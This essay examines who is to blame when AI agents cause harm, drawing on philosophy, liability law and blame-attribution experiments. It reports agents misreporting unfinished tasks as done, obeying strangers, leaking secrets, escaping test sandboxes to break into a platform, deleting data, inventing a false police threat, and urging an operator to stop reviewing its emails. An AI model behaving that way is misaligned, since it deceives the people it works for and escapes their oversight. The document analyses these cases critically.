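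A user's responsibility also depends on what he can do about a risk he knows of. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them of the bias. If that holds more widely, a user can't do his duty just by resolving to be careful. The driver with epilepsy has to let someone else drive, because concentrating harder on the road won't prevent a crash. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot may sway him has to bring in something the chatbot doesn't influence, such as a friend's opinion or a note, written before the conversation, of what would change his mind. If he knew of the risk and could easily have done this but didn't, he is derivatively responsible for what he did under the influence. He has a much better excuse if he took such precautions and they failed.

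### "The system told me"

People who get into trouble by following an AI system's advice will often defend themselves by saying that the system told them. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't tell anyone anything in the full sense of the word. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits a person to defending it with reasons and accepting what follows from it. If machines can't be responsible for their acts, they can't take on such a commitment, so they can't assert anything.

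Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a person can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she might infer the temperature from a thermometer. But the parrot hasn't vouched for anything. Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of AI systems, and that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. The testimony gap is the difficulty of finding someone who can fairly be required to vouch for the output when nobody can verify it.

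"Worthless" sounds too strong. If a smoke alarm wakes a guest in an unfamiliar house, she has a good reason to get up even if she has no idea who installed it. Sparrow and Flenady think that in almost every case someone has already vouched for the machine, so they can reply that she is really relying on the people who designed and tested such alarms. They also accept that a sensible person can vouch for a machine after watching it work reliably, without understanding how it works.

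Someone who has vouched for a machine and can say only that "the machine said so" hasn't justified the claim. Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, call this answer an attempt at exculpation, meaning that the speaker is trying to get out of the responsibility she took on. To justify the claim, she would have to explain why she thought the machine was reliable.

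The distinction is useful, but an exculpation can sometimes succeed. Suppose a nurse gives a patient too much of a drug because the hospital's dose calculator showed the wrong figure. The overdose was not justified, but she isn't to blame if the hospital had tested and approved the calculator and the figure didn't look odd. Now suppose another nurse gets the same figure from a general chatbot on her phone. Nobody with the authority to do so has vouched for the chatbot's doses, so by relying on it she has in effect vouched for it herself. That reliance is what she did wrong, so she can't use it as an excuse.

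"The system told me *to*" is usually an even weaker excuse. An employee who refuses an instruction may lose her job, but most AI systems can't penalize a user for ignoring their advice. A user who follows that advice therefore can't normally plead pressure. She can plead only that she had good reason to think it was right.

### The persuaded manager

The strength of the office manager's excuse depends partly on whether her agent's reports were accurate. Suppose the agent had sent sixty polite reminders, only nine customers had paid within a month, and she could see this in the company's accounts. In that case, the agent gave her a reason she could check, and the decision to be firm is hers.

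Suppose the agent counted a reminder as a failure if the customer hadn't paid within three days, though the firm's customers usually take about three weeks. Its reports were accurate by that measure but badly misleading. If she didn't know what it was counting, she was ignorant of something that mattered. But the payments were in the accounts, and she could have compared them with the reports in ten minutes. The supplier may have vouched for the agent's ability to send letters and track invoices, but nobody had done so for its explanation of why restaurants pay late. After weeks of reports that all supported harsher letters, a careful person would have checked them against the accounts.

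The agent influenced the manager through reports she was able to question, and that counts against her. The fact that she had come to think of the policy as her own doesn't count either way, since Beth, the brainwashed student, also endorsed her new way of life.

Even if she had a complete excuse for the new policy, that would do little to settle whether she is to blame for the threat. A company may send firm letters to people who owe it money, so she hardly needs an excuse for that. The agent didn't persuade her that it was all right to invent a police report. Her mistake, if she made one, was not checking the new letters after she changed the instruction. The agent had been told to be polite when it wrote the dozen courteous emails she had read, so they were little evidence of what it would write once she told it to be firm.

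The influence would matter more if it had affected her precautions. Suppose she had been approving every email, and the agent told her that the delays were costing the firm money and suggested that she let it send emails without her reading them. The claim about the delays may have been true, and she could have taken it into account. But she was approving the emails in case the agent's judgement was poor, and she would have been relying on that same judgement in deciding to stop. Similarly, a homeowner would be foolish to cancel an inspection because the builder said his work didn't need one, even if he honestly believed it.

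Suppose the agent itself had proposed falsely claiming that the police had been told, with figures showing that such threats work, and she had approved it. The agent's influence would not excuse her, even if the figures were accurate, because she would have known that nobody had gone to the police.

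## How is responsibility divided among the operator, the employer, the maker and outsiders?

Others besides the office manager had a part in the false threat. Her employer wanted the debts collected, a supplier sold the firm the agent, and another company may have trained the model inside it. When the café owner complains, each of them can point to the others. Whether that is a defence depends on whether responsibility is a fixed total, so that any share the supplier bears reduces the office manager's.

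### Is there only so much blame to go round?

Suppose the supplier's engineers had found in testing that the agent invented a police report about once in every thousand emails, and a manager at the supplier hid the memo reporting this. A month after the threat, a newspaper publishes the memo. If the office manager was careless to stop reading the emails, the memo doesn't make her any less to blame, because it doesn't change what she did or what she knew at the time. Blame is therefore not a fixed sum to be divided between them. The café owner now has a second person to blame, and probably to blame more severely.

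Blomberg said that Stringer and Omar could both be fully to blame for one killing. It seems that a company and its customer could also both be fully to blame for one harm.

The supplier can also affect her blame by changing what she has reason to believe. Suppose its manual had stated that the agent could not send legal threats. She would have had a good reason not to look for any, so leaving the emails unread would have been less careless. Her blame would have shrunk without moving to the supplier, because the supplier's blame can fall without hers rising. If the manual's author had tested the agent thoroughly and honestly believed the statement, the supplier would have been less to blame, perhaps not at all, but her excuse would have been just as good.

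Two people who check each other's work also can't each claim to carry only half the blame. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and a pharmacist fills the prescription without reading it, the pharmacist can't be excused because the doctor made the mistake first, since the pharmacist's job included catching such mistakes.

*Acting with AI* (2026) lists five things that courts already consider in cases of accidental harm and that matter for AI agents: control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability, and deviation from the assigned task. For most of these, one party having more doesn't mean another has less. Control comes closest to being divided that way, since an operator can't change a setting that the supplier has locked. But often two people could each have stopped an agent from sending an email, and sometimes nobody could have.

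People probably think of responsibility as a fixed sum because compensation is one. The café owner lost $600 on his weekend loan, and he should get $600 back however many people were at fault. Suppose a court puts 70% of the fault on the supplier and 30% on the firm. In some places each pays only its own share, so if the supplier has gone bankrupt, the café owner gets $180 and loses the other $420. Other places have joint and several liability, which lets him collect the whole $600 from the firm and leaves the firm to try to recover $420 from the supplier. The two systems differ in who bears the risk of a bankruptcy, but the firm was equally careless under both. The court's percentages divide the compensation, and a firm with 30% of the fault may have been just as careless as one that caused a similar harm alone.

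Thousands of people may have helped to train the model by rating its answers. It would be silly to blame any of them for the threat, because each contributed so little and could not have foreseen anything like it. Their innocence doesn't depend on how many other people were involved.

### Many hands

So many people can contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing, as Singhal (2026) recounts in *The Conscience Fallacy*. Sometimes nobody can find out who was at fault, as with the Therac-25. In harder cases, everyone did their part fairly well, and the harm came from how the parts combined.

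AI agents are prone to this because several people give them instructions at once. Hiring a lawyer or an estate agent involves two parties, but using an AI agent adds what Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls "a third person in the room", the developer, whose standing instructions apply in the background to every user request. The supplier of the collections agent may have told it to be persistent, and the office manager told it to collect ninety debts. Neither instruction calls for a false threat, but together they might have made one more likely.

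Joan Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the responsibility gap people see in AI reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we conceive of an AI system's agency. If we keep looking for responsible individuals, we face the problem of many hands; otherwise, we have to accept that a collective can itself be responsible.

It can make sense to hold a company responsible as a collective. Suppose the supplier's legal, testing and sales teams each had some reason to believe that another team was checking for false threats. Perhaps no employee is much to blame, but the company could have given somebody the job and didn't. Outsiders can criticise it for that, and people inside it can respond by changing how it works, which is much of the purpose of blame. Often a director should have noticed that nobody had the job, and then that director is to blame as well.

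The reduction doesn't seem to cover every case. Suppose a retired engineer builds a robot lawnmower by herself. It learns by trial and error on her own lawn, using no one else's data, and then does something she could not have foreseen and injures a visitor. Only one person was involved, yet Matthias's puzzle about learning machines still arises. The answer is also the same, that she was reckless, negligent or unlucky. So the number of people involved helps explain why everyone argued about the PocketOS deletion, in which a user, the maker of the coding tool, the maker of the model and a hosting company all had a part. The agent's unpredictability is a further problem that would remain even if one company had done everything.

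### The gun and the person holding it

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a person and a gun both become different when the person holds the gun, so what the person does with it belongs to the two together. He therefore rejected both the slogan of gun control supporters that guns kill people and their opponents' reply that people kill people.

Singhal applies this to AI. Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, often describe failures as things the model does, such as evading control. Singhal objects that a model gets its judgment from the people who produced the data, ranked its outputs, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. Latour's example of such delegation is a speed bump, which lets an engineer keep slowing drivers down after going home. On this view, a model that "goes rogue" has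 crossed a limit that people set, in a situation they did not foresee, and responsibility for the failure belongs to the whole chain.

Taken literally, this wouldn't help us decide whom to blame. Someone who posted an angry message about a debtor on a forum in 2012 may be part of the chain, because a model may have learned from it, but nobody should have to answer for the café owner's weekend on those grounds. Singhal avoids blaming such people by adding that only people and institutions can be accountable, each according to their "knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". But that addition provides nearly all the guidance on whom to blame, and it closely resembles the control and knowledge conditions.

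Singhal also concedes that training can produce behaviour that no contributor anticipated. Tracing such behaviour back may lead to forty people who all failed to foresee the threat, and we still have to ask which of them took an unreasonable risk.

The chain picture is more useful as advice on where to look. Singhal proposes that incident reports should identify who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. At PocketOS, such a report would have traced the deletion to the token, and then to whoever chose to issue tokens with such wide permissions.

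Singhal's argument about shared defects applies especially to the maker. One clerk's bad judgment affects only that clerk's letters, and a colleague may catch it, but a flaw in a model affects all its users at once. Running several copies doesn't help, because they all have the same flaw. Engineers call this common-mode failure. A precaution that isn't worth an afternoon of one office manager's time can be worth a month's work for a company whose model writes to a million debtors. The maker therefore has to do more than the operator to count as careful.

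### Letting the companies off

A lot of management advice now recommends naming one human owner for each AI agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) objects that this may shift blame from the companies that build and deploy agents to the nearest employee, who didn't design the system and had little power to stop it. The essay cites a panel of AI experts, 72% of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist said that describing agents this way enables "blame laundering", and the essay argues that naming an owner could have the same effect.

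Singhal thinks people often blame the model itself when they should blame the people behind it. The two complaints are compatible, because a company can say in public that its agent went rogue and still discipline the employee who signed for it.

However, if blame isn't a fixed sum, the worry can't show that users are less responsible than people say. Holding the office manager responsible doesn't excuse the supplier, and a supplier who argues that it does is making the mistake about the memo in reverse. The critics have a stronger argument about attention, because people tend to stop looking once they have found one culprit. A firm that has fired its office manager may never ask the supplier what its tests showed.

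Another worry is financial, because a supplier can use a contract to make its customers bear every loss. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that the parties to an AI supply chain can divide liability among themselves in almost any way, but that their agreement is less useful to a victim who never signed it. Such a contract can oblige the firm to pay the $600, but it can't make the office manager to blame for a test result that somebody at the supplier hid.

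### Instructions from outsiders

An agent that reads email may also do what people with no part in running it ask, since anyone who has its address can send it a message.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers interact with a handful of AI agents for two weeks. Some behaved like ordinary users and others tried to cause trouble. The agents had email accounts, files and a chat server. Each agent had an "owner", who set it up and controlled its permissions and so was roughly its operator in the sense used here. The company that supplied the underlying model was the "provider", and anyone else who dealt with the agent was a "non-owner".

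Several agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them. Agents also disclosed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without making sure the secret was gone. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't, so an owner who relied on the reports would have been misled. The agents refused some improper requests, including one to help fake the sender of an email.

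The study shows that such failures can happen, but it wasn't meant to measure how often. The agents had very wide access, their software was often buggy, and they ran on models from early 2026. An operator who gives a newer agent narrower permissions may run a much smaller risk. Still, once researchers have published results like these, an operator has a harder time claiming that nobody could have expected an agent to obey a stranger.

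Suppose a restaurant owner replies to one of the collections agent's emails and asks which other restaurants are behind on their bills, and the agent tells him. If he knew he had no right to the list, he is to blame for getting it, much as he would be for talking a new receptionist into reading out a file. The office manager may also be to blame, because she connected the agent to all ninety accounts and let it answer anyone who wrote in. The owner's dishonesty doesn't excuse her failure to take precautions, since people take them because some outsiders are dishonest.

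The operator would have a better excuse if the supplier had told her that the agent took instructions only from her, or if the outsider had got in by a method that even a specialist would not have expected, just as a householder isn't careless for failing to stop a master burglar. If the agent can't tell its operator from a stranger, every copy the supplier has sold has the same flaw, and only the supplier (or whoever trained the model) can fix it.

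Outsiders can also work for an agent without knowing what they are part of. Krook describes an online platform on which AI agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Suppose instead that an agent hires a courier to take a sealed envelope containing the false threat to the café. The courier helps to cause the harm but isn't to blame for it unless they knew about the threat. Krook expects the criminal liability of such people also to depend on what they knew.

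### What lawyers look for

In most legal systems, nobody can sue an AI agent, because only a human being or a recognised organisation can owe duties or pay damages. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and that the systems are not agents in the legal sense, since they can't give legal assent or bear responsibility. So when one does harm, a court has to find somebody else to hold liable. It may choose them because they were at fault, controlled the danger or benefited from it.

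| Rule or statement | Who answers | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous wild animals | The keeper | Control over a known danger, without fault |
| Ordinary domestic animals | The keeper | Fault, or knowing that this animal was dangerous |
| Employees' wrongs | The employer | Benefit and control, once an employee is at fault |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system | Control |
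| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | Control and benefit, once there is a defect |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system | Usually fault; it only removes a defence |
| The FTC chairman's 2026 remarks | Whoever used the agent | Control |

### Tigers, wolves and drivers

Under strict liability, or liability without fault, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it gets out and bites a passer-by, however good the cage was. The legal scholar Anat Lior uses this example in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* and would apply the same rule to AI agents, while admitting that the approach isn't currently popular. Other scholars would treat an AI agent as a product that may be defective, or ask whether the people who used it were careless.

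The keeper of a dog usually has to pay only if he was careless or knew that this particular dog was dangerous. Under this rule, the firm would probably be liable for its collections agent if it knew that the agent had already lied about repossessing a customer's ovens, but might not be if it had no warning. These results are close to the moral verdict on the two versions of the case. If courts instead treated the agent like a tiger, the firm would be liable in both versions.

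Strict liability does not require fault, but as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains, it presupposes somebody who creates a source of danger and can control it. The tiger's keeper can't control the tiger once it is out, but he could control whether to keep one, much as Himmelreich's commander could control whether to send the drone.

English law has a similar rule, from the nineteenth-century case *Rylands v Fletcher*, for people who store something on their land that is likely to do damage if it escapes. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) asks whether the rule might apply to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also asks whether an owner need only have foreseen the type of harm, or also how it would come about.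 Philosophers have the same disagreement about tracing, as the case of Jeff the middle manager showed, but a judge would have to settle it.

Seán Boddy and colleagues take the comparison with animals furthest in *Charter of the AI Forest*, an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. According to the abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they sort AI agents by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated", meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible person. Their model is medieval English law. It left most dogs alone, regulated dangerous ones through their owners and tolerated foxes, while people hunted wolves down, as Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

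Jordi Weinstock, who helped develop the scheme, gives an example of each class in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). An airline's chatbot that offers a discount by mistake is a Pomeranian, because it does little harm and everyone knows who owns it. A military AI system is a pit bull. The fox is an agent with no apparent owner that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. The wolf is an agent with no traceable owner that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet.

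For agents with owners, Boddy and colleagues propose a "digital collar" that identifies the person responsible and describes what the agent can do. Agents without owners could incorporate, somewhat like companies, and would need assets or insurance before they could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues expect that some of these agents would choose to incorporate to gain access.

The scheme would help people who now have no one to sue. It would make little difference to the café owner, who knew whom to call because the agent's emails carried the firm's name. It also can't show whether anyone is to blame. An agent may count as a wolf because the person who released it concealed his involvement, but that doesn't make him less to blame. Weinstock compares agents that people started and then forgot to stray dogs, and abandoning a dog is wrong even if nobody traces the owner. The classes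 are also not always easy to apply. Farrar offers the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf, but it soon became known whose agents they were, which makes them more like escaped pit bulls.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the user. A "user-in-charge", someone who sits where she could take the controls, can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. The company that had the car authorised answers to the regulator for how it behaves. The user must still be fit to take over when the car prompts her to, and she remains responsible for seat belts. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and ministers plan to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. The policy institute interface adopts the British legal principle that a user without effective control shouldn't bear the fault, and suggests grading AI agents by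 autonomy to help courts and insurers decide who is responsible.

This suits cars better than it would suit the collections agent. A regulator has to decide that the car is safe enough without the user-in-charge before she may look away from the road, so her trust in it is reasonable. Nobody has made such a decision about the collections agent. If operators became less responsible whenever their agents were more autonomous, they could protect themselves by approving less and reading less, when they ought to do nearly the opposite.

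### Employers and manufacturers

An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes in the course of the job. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, directs it, and can insure against mistakes. If an AI agent counted as an employee, the firm would be liable for a false threat the agent wrote, just as it would be if a clerk had written it.

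English law probably doesn't work that way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of leading lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to Solicitors Journal, the taskforce finds it difficult to apply this kind of liability directly to an AI system, which is not a legal person, but accepts that an employer may be liable for how a human employee uses one. The firm would therefore have to pay if the office manager was careless. If she took all the care anyone could ask of her, the firm would have no employee's wrong to answer for, and the café owner would need another ground for his claim. A firm that replaced a clerk with an agent could then pay for fewer false threats even if it sent just as many.

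*Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law about people who act for others to suggest a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. By analogy, an agent built for a particular field would have to meet a higher standard than a general one. This seems fair, since a debt collection agent ought to know more about debt collection than a general one, but it might encourage rich developers to build only general agents and leave the specialised ones to smaller companies that would build them less well.

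The European Union's new Product Liability Directive holds manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Someone harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by later updates under its control, which makes sense for an AI agent that changes every few weeks.

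The Directive is also relevant to whether responsibility is a fixed sum, because a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. The café owner would gain little from the Directive, because it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and his $600 loss was purely financial. He might have a claim if the threat had made him ill.

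### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The bill, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

No defendant had ever won by blaming the AI itself, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), but at least one had tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man named Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered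 it to pay Moffatt about $812.

Some supporters of the bill argued that those who reap the rewards of AI must accept the risks. The law that passed doesn't make anyone pay merely for having benefited, because the victim still has to prove the rest of the case, which usually means proving a lack of ordinary care. Business groups had feared that the law would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI system, but the final text still lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

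So in California, the careful office manager couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent did it on its own. She could say that nobody in her position would have expected it to do that, and describe her filter and morning checks. The strongest version of the tool model treats both defences the same way.

Ferguson's remarks about hammers, described earlier, were not a rule, but as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission he can enforce existing consumer protection law against businesses. He thinks this is no time for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson also criticised companies for talking about agents as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to avoid liability, and said that audit trails "tell the real story". By the end of September 2026 the Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, over agents that had got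 out of test environments.

Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed penalising Rytr, whose customers could use its AI writing tool to produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a toolmaker for what other people might do with its tool. In both cases, he put responsibility on whoever used the tool. In the incidents of 2026, the AI companies were running their own agents, so maker and user were the same. He said much less about a supplier's responsibility when a customer's agent does something that neither of them wanted, and the hammer comparison doesn't answer that question.

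Some American laws require intent as well as control. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that the main federal law against hacking applies only if a person accesses a computer intentionally. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that under this law a person, not the AI agent, accesses the computer. Mike Masnick points out on the website Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person. Someone who runs an agent carelessly may not have meant it to break into anything, in which case he may be to blame for the break-in without being guilty of hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, that experts doubt whether existing law covers such agents, and that members of Congress are drafting bills.

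### What a legal rule can show

Suppose the firm has offices in San Francisco, London and Munich, and its agent sends the same threat from each. The three office managers knew the same things and had taken the same precautions. Because legal rules differ, the firm might owe compensation in one city and not in another, but that would not make any one manager more to blame than the others.

Lawmakers often choose rules for reasons that have little to do with blame, such as compensating victims, encouraging businesses to take care and keeping trials short. A contribution to Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that if liability depended on intention, people might escape it by using AI programs, which lack human-like intentions. That is a good reason to write a law that doesn't require intention, but it isn't evidence of what anyone intended. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further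 and argues that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's state of mind. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it to allocate blame and manage risk.

So whether a firm has to pay doesn't show whether it did wrong. It can owe damages under a strict liability rule without being at fault, and it can win a case simply because the café owner couldn't prove causation.

Rules that do depend on fault are better evidence. When judges decide what ordinary care requires of people who run dangerous machines, they have usually heard both sides and looked closely at the facts, and they can draw on a long record of similar cases. Someone who wants to know whether the office manager should have read more of the emails could usefully ask how courts have treated firms that left other risky equipment unattended. But judges can be wrong, and the record for AI agents is still very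 short.

A law can also change what people owe each other. Driving on the right is not wrong in itself, but it is reckless in Britain, where drivers rely on each other to keep left. If a law required every AI agent to carry a label identifying its operator, customers would come to rely on the label, and an operator who removed it would wrong them in a way she wouldn't today.

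## Whom do people blame, and does delegating change how they act?

A judge hearing the café owner's case has to follow the law, but the owner's friends and customers can blame whomever they like. Psychologists study such reactions by giving volunteers a short invented story about a harm and asking how much each party was to blame. Other researchers have studied whether people behave worse when they hand a task to a machine.

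### The nurse and the triage system

*In the loop, out of sync*, presented in 2026, reports two experiments with 780 participants. The experiments used a story in which a hospital's AI system wrongly rates a new patient as low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

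In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions. The nurse either had to approve every decision ("in the loop"), supervised the system and stepped in only when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no control once it was running ("out of the loop"). People held her about equally responsible whether she approved each decision or only supervised, and far less responsible when she was out of the loop (Cohen's *d* above 1.39). Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three versions.

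The office manager was on the loop, since she could read her agent's emails and pause it at any time. If the finding applies to her, people will blame her about as much as if she had approved the threat. That seems too harsh, because she hadn't read the email, and someone who read it before approving it would have seen the lie. A nurse who reads a triage rating may see nothing wrong with it, so approving it may not differ much from supervising. The finding may therefore not hold for harms that are easy to spot.

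The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't meet them, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible. The researchers call these effects pronounced, though they account for only about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. Only a short abstract seems to have appeared, so outsiders can't yet check the wording of the stories or whether the pattern holds in the other scenarios mentioned in the abstract.

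### An override nobody could use

People may also blame an operator more because she had a manual control, even if she had no chance to use it. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to someone who could in theory have taken over from a machine, even if that person lacked the time or ability to do so. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes a similar result for partly automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, although they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid them.

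Participants may have blamed the driver because they imagined that the driver could have grabbed the wheel in time, in which case they were wrong. Or they may have thought that a driver who has a manual mode could have used it from the start. That would be derivative responsibility, and it could be quite reasonable. Similarly, nobody at PocketOS could have stopped the deletion within nine seconds, but someone could have restricted the agent's access the week before. A blame rating alone doesn't show which reason a participant had in mind.

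### When the system chooses the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American volunteers about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts and caused financial losses. They varied what the user had asked for, and each volunteer rated the user and the system on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What the user told the system to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
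|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the system chose both goal and means | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user far less when she had asked only for money. More surprisingly, they blamed her no less when she hadn't asked for money at all. Some of them may have blamed her just for using the system. Participants also disagreed a lot. When Carro and Lagnado first ran the "make money" version, with 50 people, the user's average blame rating was 45 and the standard deviation was 35, so some participants must have nearly excused her while others blamed her heavily.

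These participants were quite willing to blame an AI system, although most philosophers think that one can't be to blame for anything. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) suggests a reason. In its three studies, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The hacking system had plainly broken one, while the user who asked for money hadn't.

Carro and Lagnado's participants did, however, blame humans more than machines for choosing to hack. In another experiment, the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. A person who was told only to make money and chose to hack got a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for a system that made the same choice. A person who hacked because the system had ordered it still got about 87, so the order reduced the blame only slightly.

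### Where the machine's blame goes

A court can't make an AI system pay. If jurors think the system was partly at fault, they must assign its share of the fault to another party or drop it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system in at least one case.

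The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. One juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. The juror changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell even though the system's 15% had to be reassigned. Another juror who started with the same figures added the system's 15% to the company's share.

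In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the system, jurors moved some of its fault to the user or the victim. But this figure includes jurors who just scaled up everyone's share to reach 100% again. Only 27% shifted more fault to the user or the victim than scaling alone would have. That still matters to someone like the café owner, whose compensation might shrink because a juror first blamed a machine and then had to reassign that blame.

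### Sharing a job with a machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked whether a person is blamed more when her teammate is an AI system than when it is another person. They ran four studies with 1,801 participants, using stories about an error in a two-member team that processed bank loans. The stories did not show which member had caused the error, and participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two.

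In one study, participants judged a team that had falsified clients' financial information. They gave an employee about 65% of the responsibility when her teammate was an AI system and 51% when it was a colleague. For a mere filing error, the figures were 65% and 54%. People also took more responsibility themselves when they imagined working with an AI system. In a case of discriminatory lending, they took 56% of it, compared with 45% when they imagined working with a person. The researchers find this striking because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves.

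The proposed explanation is that people see an AI system as less autonomous than a colleague. Participants did rate it as less autonomous, and this difference statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the effect. Two other explanations had less support. Participants paired with an AI system didn't feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and how much of a mind participants attributed to their teammate didn't explain how they divided responsibility.

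The slider makes the result harder to interpret. Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants should have split the responsibility evenly, on average, because they had no reason to suspect either teammate more. But anyone who thinks that machines can't be responsible ought to give the human all of it, and by that standard 65% is low. The slider also always divides the same total, so someone who thought the error was nobody's fault couldn't say so. The studies therefore show that the human's share grows, but not that people would be angrier with her.

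People blamed the machine more than its user in the hacking story, but less than its human teammate at the bank. This is probably because the hacking system had visibly done something wrong by itself, while at the bank nobody knew who had done what. When the facts are unclear, people seem to blame the human more.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

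One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and a misleading gauge led them to think there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had kept the reactor running. But within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

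The pattern was similar after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel, and video showed her glancing down just before the impact. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking.

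By contrast, the press blamed the machine for the Therac-25 overdoses. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when the news breaks before anyone has investigated the causes. The office manager is in that position on Monday morning, because the café owner has only a frightening email and her phone number.

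Elish draws on press coverage of a few accidents, mostly in America, so her cases can't show how common the pattern is. They also don't show that the operators were blameless. The safety driver, for example, wasn't watching the road, which was her job. Calling people moral crumple zones already assumes that they are getting more blame than they deserve. Whether they are depends on how much control they had and what they should have known.

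### Explaining a decision someone else made

Some people have to defend an AI system's decisions every day, even when there has been no accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors used AI systems as assistants and made the final decisions themselves. In the banks, software approved or refused loans and the staff told customers the result. In the management group, the system's schedule or recommendation was the default, and anyone who departed from it had to explain why.

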